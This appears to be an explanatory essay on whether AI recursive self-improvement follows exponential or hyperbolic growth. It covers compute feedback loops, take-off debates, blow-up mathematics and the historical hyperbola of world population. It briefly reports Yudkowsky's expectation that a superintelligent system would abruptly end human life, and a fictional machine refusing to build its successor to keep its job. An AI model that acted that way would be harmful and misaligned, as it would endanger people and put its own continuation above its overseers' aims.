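# Hyperbolic growth of computing resources as a model of recursive self-improvement, compared with exponential scaling

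## What grows when AI improves AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do some or all of the work of making better AI systems, which then do that work better. A partial form already exists. AI has found faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks, and AI companies use their models to write code for the next ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) applies the term to the whole range from humans doing almost all of the research to AI doing all of it, and he includes cases where the gains soon peter out.

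How this process affects the pace of progress is less clear. Suppose human researchers double some measure of AI every two years. With AI's help they might double it every year instead, which is still exponential growth because the doubling time, though shorter, stays constant. Or the help might itself improve with every doubling, so that one doubling takes twelve months, the next six and the one after that three. The growth rate then keeps rising, and because 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24, the measure passes every finite level within two years. This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, and the simplest models of a sudden AI take-off have this shape. Ord finds an intermediate case quite plausible, in which the growth rate climbs for a while and then settles at a higher level.

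### Compute, efficiency and capability

Physical compute is the number of calculations per second that a stock of chips can perform. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that each unit of physical compute yields with the algorithms available at the time. Effective compute is the product of the two. A company that doubles its chips and triples its software efficiency has six times the effective compute, and can run six times as many copies of the same AI system. Separating the two factors is useful because adding chips takes factories, electricity and money, while a better algorithm can run on every existing chip at once.

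*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives rough estimates of growth over the past decade. Each year, compute per dollar grew about 1.5-fold, spending on compute about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Multiplied together, these give 11.25-fold annual growth in effective compute, which they round down to tenfold. They stress that every factor is uncertain, and cite one estimate of sixfold for algorithms alone. At tenfold a year, effective compute doubles about every 3.6 months and would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade. Exponential growth at this rate is therefore already an extreme forecast, even without a feedback loop.

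Capability, meaning what a system can do, is different from compute, and there is no agreed formula relating the two. When compute grows exponentially, capability does too if it is proportional to compute, but it grows only linearly if each further step requires ten times the compute of the last. Genewein and colleagues think either case is possible, or anything in between.

Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players, so their progress looks linear. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. A blow-up, where the curve passes every finite level before a fixed date, doesn't depend on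 this choice of scale, because if a quantity blows up, its logarithm does too, by the same date.

Even so, effective compute could grow explosively while capability did not. Much recent progress relies on training tasks where a program can check the answer, and Ord notes that current methods might stall on tasks without such a check, however much compute they had. He also notes that recent growth models tend to plot efficiency instead of intelligence, because intelligence is so hard to measure. These models therefore describe a "labour explosion", with ever more AI workers who need not be any smarter than the first. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, since the workers could also spend their time making AI smarter.

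### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. He left implicit that those machines could design still better ones, and concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

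Good's argument does not include a rate. He comes closest to giving one in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since people are easier to make by the usual method. Good thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This is a guess, offered without a derivation, about how fast the cost rises just above human level. He also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong, but the error is evidence about how hard the first machine is to build and hardly bears on what happens after it.

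The larger gap is that Good never settles whether each step gets easier or harder. If the first machine takes a year to design a successor that is 10 per cent better, and later steps also take a year each but yield 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. If every machine manages 10 per cent in a year, growth is exponential. If every machine manages 10 per cent but takes only nine-tenths as long as its predecessor, growth is hyperbolic and blows up ten years after the start. Good's argument assumes only that each machine designs a better one, which is true in all three cases.

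Better machines search for improvements faster, but the easy improvements are found first, so later ones take more searching. Which case applies depends on which effect is stronger. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, starts from Good's paragraph and treats the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment" as an open problem.

### Three feedback loops

AI can raise effective compute by finding better algorithms, by designing better chips, and by earning the money to buy more of them.

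The algorithmic loop has the shortest delays because it doesn't require building anything. When AI systems find a better training method or a more efficient way to run a model, the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, who look for the next improvement. The loop sustains itself if each doubling of cumulative research effort produces more than one doubling of software efficiency, and fades if it produces less. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, estimates from past algorithmic research allow for fewer than one doubling of efficiency per doubling of effort but leave a good chance of more than one.

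Better chip designs raise physical compute instead. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has already produced optimisations for the circuits of production chips. But improved chips have to be manufactured before AI researchers can use them, and the wait depends heavily on what has changed. The wait is shorter for a new design that uses an existing manufacturing process. Ord expects improvements such as a successor to today's most advanced lithography, the technique for printing circuits onto silicon, to take decades. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff brought the idea of hyperbolic growth into the subject by modelling AI researchers who speed up the improvement of the computers they run on.

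In the third loop, AI systems earn revenue, their owners use it to buy more chips, and the chips run more AI, which earns more revenue. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes the general version in an analysis of economic growth, where more capital produces more output, which becomes more capital. A wide range of growth models predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour.

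Buying more chips with the earnings from existing ones produces only exponential growth by itself. If each chip earns enough to pay for a fifth of a new chip every year, the stock grows by 20 per cent a year whatever its size. The doubling time shrinks only if something else improves, for instance if chips get cheaper or the AI on each chip earns more. So the earnings loop needs better algorithms, chip designs or technology elsewhere in the economy to produce a hyperbola. However, it can keep going when research stalls. Good made a similar point about a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could still transform itself by adding new equipment.

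### Hard and gradual take-off

Take-off is the rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. *AI takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a hard take-off as one that lasts minutes, days or months, and a soft or gradual take-off as one that lasts years or decades.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected a gradual take-off. In a 2018 essay, he proposed testing this by whether world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have slightly worse AI, which would already transform the world almost as much.

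In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the last step of Christiano's essay. He argued that a forerunner with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect. His main example was chimpanzees, which share nearly all of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. Christiano had answered in the essay that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small genetic change had still opened up a huge range of skills at once, so such jumps must exist somewhere among the possible designs. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until a superintelligent system abruptly ended human life.

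This disagreement is about thresholds and doesn't settle the shape of the growth curve. Christiano expected something close to a hyperbola. In his blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, he listed the doubling times of world output as 1,000 years for the doubling that ended in AD 1000, 100 years for the one that ended in 1860, and 15 years for the one that ended in 1975. He then sketched a future in which successive doublings take 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years, but said he had little idea whether the sequence would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075. If the doubling time kept halving after that, all the remaining doublings, however many, would fit into another six months.

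Yet Christiano's sketch passes his own test for a gradual take-off. Output grows by a factor of about 2.6 in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and the test requires only a factor of 2. Christiano called the extrapolation speculative, and his own figures show doubling times lengthening again after 1975, to 20 years and more. Even if the extrapolation proves wrong, it illustrates that a curve can be hyperbolic and still give the world decades of visible acceleration.

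Growth can also be very fast without being hyperbolic. If an AI project's effective compute doubled every day, it would grow a thousandfold in ten days. Most people would call that a hard take-off, though the growth is exponential. The usual vocabulary obscures this distinction. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that "slow" conflates smoothness with timing, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead. In a smooth take-off, AI contributes to AI development throughout, so powerful systems may well arrive sooner than in a sharp one, where developers make serious use of AI only towards the end.

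### Infinity in a model

Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity at t*, the date when a hyperbola does. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity (the popular term "the Singularity" is looser and also covers fast take-offs with no such date). A model of a physical process must fail before it reaches a singularity, but it can still be useful until it fails, just as an exponential describes a young population well even though food or space eventually runs short and the curve flattens into an S. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions usually bend hyperbolic growth into an S too, far short of the singularity, and that nobody knows where those frictions set in for AI research. What matters is how high the curve gets first. In the earlier example, with doublings of 12, 6 and 3 months, if no doubling can take less than a month, the hyperbola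 fails after four of them, six weeks before t*, with the quantity at 16 times its starting level. If the minimum is a day, the hyperbola holds until about a day and a half before t*, when the quantity is at 512 times its starting level.

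## How hyperbolic growth differs from exponential growth

Exponential and hyperbolic growth are solutions of the same equation. Let A be the growing quantity, such as effective compute, and let dA/dt be its gain per unit of time. Suppose the gain depends only on the current level:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace of growth, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly that pace depends on the current level, A. When A doubles, the gain per year doubles if p = 1, quadruples if p = 2, and rises by 41 per cent if p = 0.5. Dividing the yearly gain by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p − 1), which stays constant if p = 1, falls as A rises if p is below 1, and rises with A if p is above 1.

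### Solving the equation

Moving everything that involves A to the left gives A^(−p) dA = k dt. The next step is to integrate (add up) both sides from time 0, when the level is A0, to time t. For p = 1, the left side comes to ln(A/A0), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the right side comes to kt. Hence

A(t) = A0 × e^(kt)

which is an exponential. Its doubling time is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k, whatever the level.

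For every other p, the left side comes to (A^(1 − p) − A0^(1 − p))/(1 − p). Setting this equal to kt and solving for A gives

A(t) = A0 × (1 + (1 − p)gt)^(1/(1 − p))

where g = kA0^(p − 1) is the growth rate at the start.

If p is below 1, the large bracket grows linearly with time and A grows as a power of it, so A is linear in time for p = 0 and quadratic for p = 0.5. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before, and exponential growth at any rate eventually overtakes A.

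If p is above 1, the term (1 − p)gt is negative, so the bracket shrinks from 1 towards 0. The power outside it is negative too, and a negative power of a number close to 0 is enormous. A therefore passes every finite level before the bracket reaches 0, which happens at

t* = 1/(g(p − 1))

The date t* can also be an upper bound for a process that doesn't follow the equation exactly. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) show in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* that if the gain is always at least kA^p, with p above 1, the blow-up comes no later than t*. They also show that no blow-up can occur if p is 1 or less and k stays bounded.

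The blow-up date, t*, is very sensitive to p when p is close to 1. If growth starts at 69 per cent a year, compounded continuously (the rate at which an exponential doubles every year), t* is 1.4 years for p = 2, about 14 years for p = 1.1 and 144 years for p = 1.01. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and, with the other constants set to 1, got a blow-up at t = n. As n grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the blow-up comes later, but it disappears only in the limit, where the curve becomes an exponential. Moravec had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a blow-up.

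Growth is exponential at p = 1 and hyperbolic at any p above 1, but when p is only slightly above 1, the two curves can look alike for a long time. After ten years, the hyperbola with p = 1.01 has grown about 1,320-fold and the exponential 1,024-fold.

### Shrinking doubling times

The equation does not depend on the date, so the formula for t* works from any point on the curve, with the current growth rate r in place of g. The time left before the blow-up is always 1/((p − 1)r). When A doubles, r rises by a factor of 2^(p − 1), so the time left and the time for the next doubling are both divided by that factor. Each doubling takes half as long as the last for p = 2, and about 0.87 times as long for p = 1.2.

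Under hyperbolic growth, the reciprocal of the growth rate therefore falls linearly over time, reaching zero at t*, while under exponential growth it stays constant.

This comparison uses an exponential that doubles every year and two hyperbolas whose first doubling also takes a year. All three start at a level of 1.

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbola, p = 1.2 | Hyperbola, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
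| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 11.7 | – |
| 5 | 32 | 183 | – |
| 7 | 128 | 137,000 | – |

The hyperbola with p = 2 is the earlier example of doublings that take 12, 6 and 3 months. It starts more slowly than the exponential, growing at 50 per cent a year rather than 69, and stays below it for the first year. After 1.9 years it is more than five times as high.

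With p = 1.2, the hyperbolic curve blows up at about 7.7 years. Its first ten doublings take about 5.8 years, compared with ten years for the exponential, and the tenth takes about three and a half months. All later doublings fit into the remaining 1.9 years. Yet for the first two years the curve stays within about 12 per cent of the exponential, so early data with even moderate errors could fit either.

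### A test for any growth law

There is no guarantee that AI progress follows a power of A. Ord therefore replaces kA^p with an arbitrary function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A), and asks how long A takes to climb from its starting level to infinity. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), because time is distance divided by speed. The whole climb takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

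If this integral converges to a finite number, A blows up at that time. If it diverges, A may grow forever but is finite at every date. The test also requires f(A) to be positive at every level of A from the starting value up, since growth would otherwise stall.

An equivalent test is to add up the durations of successive doublings. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed fraction, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes equally long and the total time is infinite.

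The law dA/dt = kA log A lies between these two cases. Its proportional growth rate, k log A, rises by the same amount each time A doubles. The doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. If A starts at 2 and takes a year to reach 4, it squares itself every year, reaching 16 after two years, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and more than 4 billion after five. This is double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. It is also super-exponential, because it eventually overtakes every exponential.

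A curve that never blows up can also be far ahead of one that does. This double exponential and the hyperbola for p = 1.2 both double in their first year. After that, the double exponential has grown by a larger factor until about 50 millionths of a second before the hyperbola blows up.

Growth can get even closer to the boundary without blowing up. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, and each further nested logarithm adds another exponential level. But raising the last logarithm to any power above 1 causes a blow-up. Moravec found the same pattern. A growth rate of 1 + log A gave a double exponential, and squaring that expression gave a curve that blows up at t = 1.

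Ord thinks the form A log A could arise when the factors A and log A have different origins. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another. Their combined output is then proportional to A log A. He concedes that the conditions for this are narrow, since duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth below A log A. Many more cases avoid a blow-up once each round of improvement has a minimum duration.

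The distinction also affects what counts as an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves that term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition that the growth rate rises with the level, A, while outside inputs stay fixed. This holds when the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is above 1, meaning that a 1 per cent increase in A raises dA/dt by more than 1 per cent.

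When f(A) = A log A, its elasticity is 1 + 1/ln A, or about 1.14 when A is a thousand, 1.07 at a million and 1.04 at a trillion. Growth therefore keeps accelerating, but A never becomes infinite in finite time. An elasticity that stayed above 1.01 at all levels of A would guarantee such a blow-up, but nobody can measure it at all levels. Cunningham and colleagues also expect elasticities to change as bottlenecks appear, which would turn some accelerations into temporary growth spurts. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither prove nor exclude a blow-up unless the form of f(A) is already known.

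The test also works when the feedback runs through several quantities. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) restates Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model in two equations. In the first, spending on AI adds to the research community in proportion to how much computing power a dollar buys. In the second, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. When the two are combined, the community's growth contains the square of its size, so the integral converges.

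Sandberg counts from when AI reaches near-human ability and assumes that human researchers alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. If the initial spending adds the equivalent of the whole community of human researchers each year, the blow-up comes after four to five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21 to 22. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the blow-up take less than five times as long, because the feedback soon has more effect than the initial spending.

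### Rising growth rates without a blow-up

A rising growth rate always leads to hyperbolic growth in the simplest models, but not in general. In Ord's counterexample, some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on. The growth rate rises in a straight line, at 0.1t after t months, and the measure grows as e^(0.05t²). This gives a 1,300-fold increase in the first year and a factor of about 3 trillion after two years. Unlike a hyperbola, however, the measure is finite on every date, and it grows more slowly than a double exponential.

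These figures are a poor match for a hyperbola. If 10, 20 and 30 per cent are growth rates measured a month apart, their reciprocals are 10, 5 and 3.3 months, which do not lie on a straight line as a hyperbola's would. A hyperbola that went from 10 to 20 per cent in a month would become infinite a month later. A more gradual one might have monthly growth rates of 10, 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 per cent, whose reciprocals are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and become infinite in the sixth month. With real data, measurement error would make the comparison less clear.

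The table below lists these laws from slowest to fastest feedback. In the column on doubling times, n is the number of doublings so far.

| Gain dA/dt proportional to | Shape of A over time | Doubling times | Blow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | Straight line | Each twice the last | No |
| A^0.5 | Quadratic | Each 1.41 times the last | No |
| A | Exponential | Constant | No |
| A √(log A) | Like e^(t²) | Shrink like 1/√n | No |
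| A log A | Double exponential | Shrink like 1/n | No |
| A (log A)² | Like e^(1/(t* − t)) | Shrink like 1/n² | Yes |
| A^1.2 | Like 1/(t* − t)^5 | Each 0.87 of the last | Yes |
| A² | Like 1/(t* − t) | Each half the last | Yes |
| e^A | Like −log(t* − t) | Shrink faster than by any fixed fraction | Yes |

The last row matters because its curve describes the logarithm of a hyperbola. This curve rises more slowly than any hyperbola for almost the entire time and catches up only in the final instant.

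### From compute to capability

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, each doubling of compute adds one step, and an exponential becomes a straight line. For a hyperbola, the number of steps after time t is

(1/(p − 1)) × log2(1/(1 − t/t*))

This still goes to infinity at t*, but each halving of the remaining time adds only 1/(p − 1) steps, which is one step for p = 2 and five for p = 1.2.

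In the example with p = 2, capability has doubled only 20 times one minute before the blow-up. If each doubling takes at least one day, the minimum considered earlier, the hyperbolic model stops holding after nine doublings, seven of them in the last six months before the blow-up. The exponential doubles twice over the same two years. On a logarithmic scale, the blow-up therefore matters much less in practice, because the curve is still at a modest height when physical limits stop it.

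In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, which makes knowledge the logarithm of computing power. If humans alone add to knowledge at a steady pace, knowledge grows linearly and computing power grows exponentially. But if computers alone produce knowledge, at a rate proportional to their power, both quantities reach infinity at the same finite time.

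His most realistic version has humans working steadily while computers gradually overtake them. Computing power grows almost perfectly exponentially while the computers' contribution is small, and hyperbolically afterwards, so a long record of exponential growth doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth later. In his equations, computing power becomes infinite exactly one doubling time of the exponential period after the computers' contribution equals that of the humans. If computing power had been doubling every two years, this would happen two years after the contributions became equal.

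Moravec called his assumption about knowledge "surely too optimistic" because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. Most of the weaker links he tried between knowledge and computing power still produced a blow-up, including one in which computing power grew only as the square of knowledge. Growth became exponential when the two were proportional.

Some evidence supports a logarithmic scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined the results of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, without assuming any relation to compute. The scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, tenfold more compute added about 0.4 points on average. For comparison, GPT-5 scored about 0.56 points above GPT-4.5. The Llama estimate rests on only four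 models per family, and the gain varied by more than half between families.

But the same data can make capability look exponential. Ho and colleagues also compared their scores with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. The score tracked the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, and the two slopes together imply that tenfold more compute lengthens the time horizon about fourfold. If compute grew exponentially at a steady rate, the same models would therefore show linear growth in score and exponential growth in time horizon.

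The growth exponent p therefore has no meaning until the scale is fixed. For example, taking the logarithm of an exponential changes its p from 1 to 0. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from benchmark results, and they hold that their estimate doesn't change under any rescaling of the underlying error rates that preserves their order. This can't be true in general, because such a rescaling can amount to taking a logarithm, which changes p. Cunningham and colleagues handle the problem better, because rescaling capability in their model doesn't change the overall strength of the feedback loop. If a rescaling makes capability respond more strongly to algorithms, it also makes research respond less strongly to capability.

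Measuring progress on a scale with an upper limit can remove the blow-up. Ord's example is the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system fails once in every ten hours of work, and its failure rate then falls linearly to zero over ten months. The mean time between failures is 10 hours at the start, 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and it goes to infinity in the tenth. This is an exact hyperbola with p = 2, even though the failure rate falls by the same amount each month. The system would then be completely reliable at those tasks but no better at any others.

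Capability can also accelerate sharply when compute grows only exponentially. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models compute as doubling every six months and measures capability on an index from 0 (AI that automates coding) to 1 (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field). Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, but the same amount of compute produces research ten times as fast at the top of the index as at the bottom. In the model, AI takes about 15 months to get through the first half of the index and about 3 months to get through the second.

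If better AI did not speed up research, the same equations would give about 30 months for the whole index and 9 months for its second half. So growing compute explains part of the late rise, and feedback from capability makes it much steeper. If extended beyond the top of the index, the equations would blow up little more than a month later. But the steep ending depends on the tenfold speed-up, which is an assumption of the model.

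### Kurzweil's double exponential

The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who is closely associated with the idea of a technological Singularity, doesn't expect a mathematical singularity, in which growth reaches infinity in a finite time. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he showed that any exponent above 1 leads to a mathematical singularity, and then argued for double-exponential growth instead.

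He derived it in two ways. In the first, computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, which gives an ordinary exponential. He then assumed that the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially. Since these multiply the rate at which knowledge accumulates, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. His second derivation used a network effect. If each user's benefit from a network rises with the logarithm of the number of users, the total value is proportional to n log n, and applying the same form to knowledge gives the law A log A.

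Sandberg objects to the first derivation because resources have no reason to grow independently of knowledge. Better technology makes an economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computers. If resources rose with even the fifth root of knowledge, the result would be the hyperbola with p = 1.2. Resources that rose only with the logarithm of knowledge would lead back to A log A and no blow-up, so Sandberg slightly overstates the case in suggesting that any positive feedback would produce one. Still, Kurzweil's conclusion holds only if the feedback from knowledge to resources is absent or extremely weak.

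Kurzweil also cited historical data, which he said showed computing power per dollar doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by the time he wrote. If those periods are about equally far apart, the doubling time fell linearly, as it does in hyperbolic growth. In double exponential growth, it would shrink by a constant fraction, from 3 years to 2 and then to about 1.3. Three rounded figures are too few to decide between the curves, but they don't favour Kurzweil's double exponential.

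His other reason was that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Sandberg describes economists who turned a similar objection into a rule that a plausible growth law must not give infinite knowledge at a finite future date or zero knowledge at a finite past one. If A grows at a rate proportional to a power of A, only exponential growth satisfies both conditions. Sandberg replies that no growth model has to hold for all time. The rule would even exclude linear growth, which reaches zero if traced back far enough.

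Finite resources are nearly as much of a problem for Kurzweil's curve. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every year exceeds 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, after just over eight years.

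## World population, an earlier hyperbolic curve

World population is the best-known real example of hyperbolic growth. It roughly followed a hyperbola for about two thousand years and stopped in the late twentieth century, so it offers evidence about what can drive such growth and what can end it.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to the historical record of world population. They concluded in *Science* that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. When that date passed, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

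### The doomsday formula

Models of animal populations usually assume that members compete for food, so that growth slows as numbers rise. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ because they communicate and can act together. A larger population might then cope better with its environment, and its growth rate would rise with its size. They made the growth rate proportional to an unknown power of population and estimated that power from 24 published figures for world population, which ran from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit was

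N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is population and t is the year. Because the power is so close to 1, population is almost inversely proportional to the time left. The growth exponent p is about 2.01, and each doubling takes about half of the time remaining before the blow-up.

The published figures typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. The blow-up date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so naming the day was a joke, as the economist Michael Kremer also presumes in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). But the paper gave a reason to take the curve itself seriously, which was that Charlemagne could have used the same formula and the evidence of his own time to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

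The table compares the formula with later population estimates. The figures up to 1990 are Kremer's, and the 1998 figure comes from the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998). The last row is for the month when the population reached 8 billion, by the United Nations' estimate.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
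| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 1998 | 6.41 | 6.0 |
| November 2022 | 45 | 8.0 |

For more than thirty years after the paper appeared, there were more people than it had predicted. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994, according to the mathematician Brad Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*.

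David Roodman (2020), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Population grew by 2.0 per cent a year in the 1960s, when the hyperbolic formula implied 1.6, and by 1.8 per cent in the 1980s, when it implied 2.4. The growth rate fell below the formula's in the 1970s, but the population was already far enough above the curve to stay there until the mid-1990s, so someone tracking only population size would have noticed the end of hyperbolic growth about twenty years late.

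### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer supplied the economic model that von Foerster and his colleagues' equation lacked. In his model, a larger population develops more technology, which increases food production, which in turn supports a larger population.

The loop starts with invention, and Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of the size of the population. An invention takes the same work to make however many people use it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for anyone else. Doubling the population therefore doubles the number of inventions, and everyone can use all of them. If T is the level of technology, N is the population and c is the research productivity of one person, T grows at a proportional rate of cN.

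Ideas then raise the food supply. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less food than the last. With one of Kremer's illustrative values, output is T × N^(2/3). Output per person is then T/N^(1/3), which rises with technology (T) and falls with population (N).

Finally, Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows when income is above a subsistence level and shrinks when income is below it. Any gain in income therefore increases the population until income returns to its original level. For T/N^(1/3) to stay constant, N must rise as the cube of T, so a 1 per cent gain in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people.

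Since technology grows at the rate cN, and population grows three times as fast as technology, the growth rate of population is 3cN. It is proportional to population itself, and

dN/dt = 3cN²

This is the hyperbola with p = 2, almost exactly what von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting a curve.

The result still holds if ideas get harder to find. Kremer considers a version, due to the economist Charles Jones, in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. With a constant number of inventors, the growth rate of technology would fall steadily. But each advance supports a larger population, with more inventors, so the exponent only drops from 2 to about 1.67, which still gives a blow-up.

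### How Kremer tested the model

Kremer's first test used 37 intervals between population estimates, from one million BC to 1990. In most versions of the test, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. When he estimated the exponent p from the data, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4.

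Random errors in the old figures can't easily explain why larger populations grew faster. If historians underestimate the population at some date, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly, which would hide the pattern. The relation weakens in some periods, such as those that end with the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, and growth in the two most recent decades of the data already falls below the line.

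A correlation over time can't show that larger populations caused technological progress, so Kremer also looked for places that had developed separately. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas largely cut contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all five began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

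By 1500, five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, with its hunter-gatherers. Tasmania came fourth, as its people lacked even the boomerang and stone tools with handles. Flinders Island came last, its population having died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. If every ordering of the five were equally likely, this one would have a 1 in 120 chance.

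That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and five regions are too few to separate the two effects. The model also predicts quantities poorly. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated density.

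He has a better argument against the main alternative, in which technology accelerates by itself, regardless of population. This would reproduce the history of population only if a doubling of technology raised technology's growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such jump in its growth rate.

### How the hyperbola ended

The simple model assumes that population adjusts instantly to the food supply. In reality, population growth has a maximum rate, and accelerating technology eventually improved faster than population could grow. Income per person then rose above subsistence and kept rising.

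Population growth rose with income when incomes were low, but fell as incomes rose further. Kremer lists several explanations for the reversal, including the higher value of parents' time, especially women's, and the growing importance of education, which makes each child more expensive to raise. Worldwide, fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman (2020) cites in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

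The 1960 paper argued that technology would keep up with demand for food, so people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, it proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would cut the average family to just over two children, and suggested heavy taxes on larger families as one method. Average fertility has since fallen most of the way to that level, in most countries without compulsion.

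"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) correctly predicted that food would not limit population growth. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, and people kept having ideas that raised it. But higher output stopped leading to faster population growth, decades before population reached any physical limit.

This may also explain why income growth in the richest countries has been so steady. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that, in the most plausible models, ideas get harder to find, so even exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population. If more output no longer leads to more people, these models give no reason to expect growth to accelerate. Growth has not sped up since about 1880.

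### World output and a blow-up in 2047

Until 1973, total economic output accelerated in much the same way as population. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), output above subsistence rose roughly as the square of population, so when population followed a hyperbola with p = 2, this output roughly followed one with p = 1.5. Total output might have stayed on a hyperbola even after population stopped following one, since people were getting richer.

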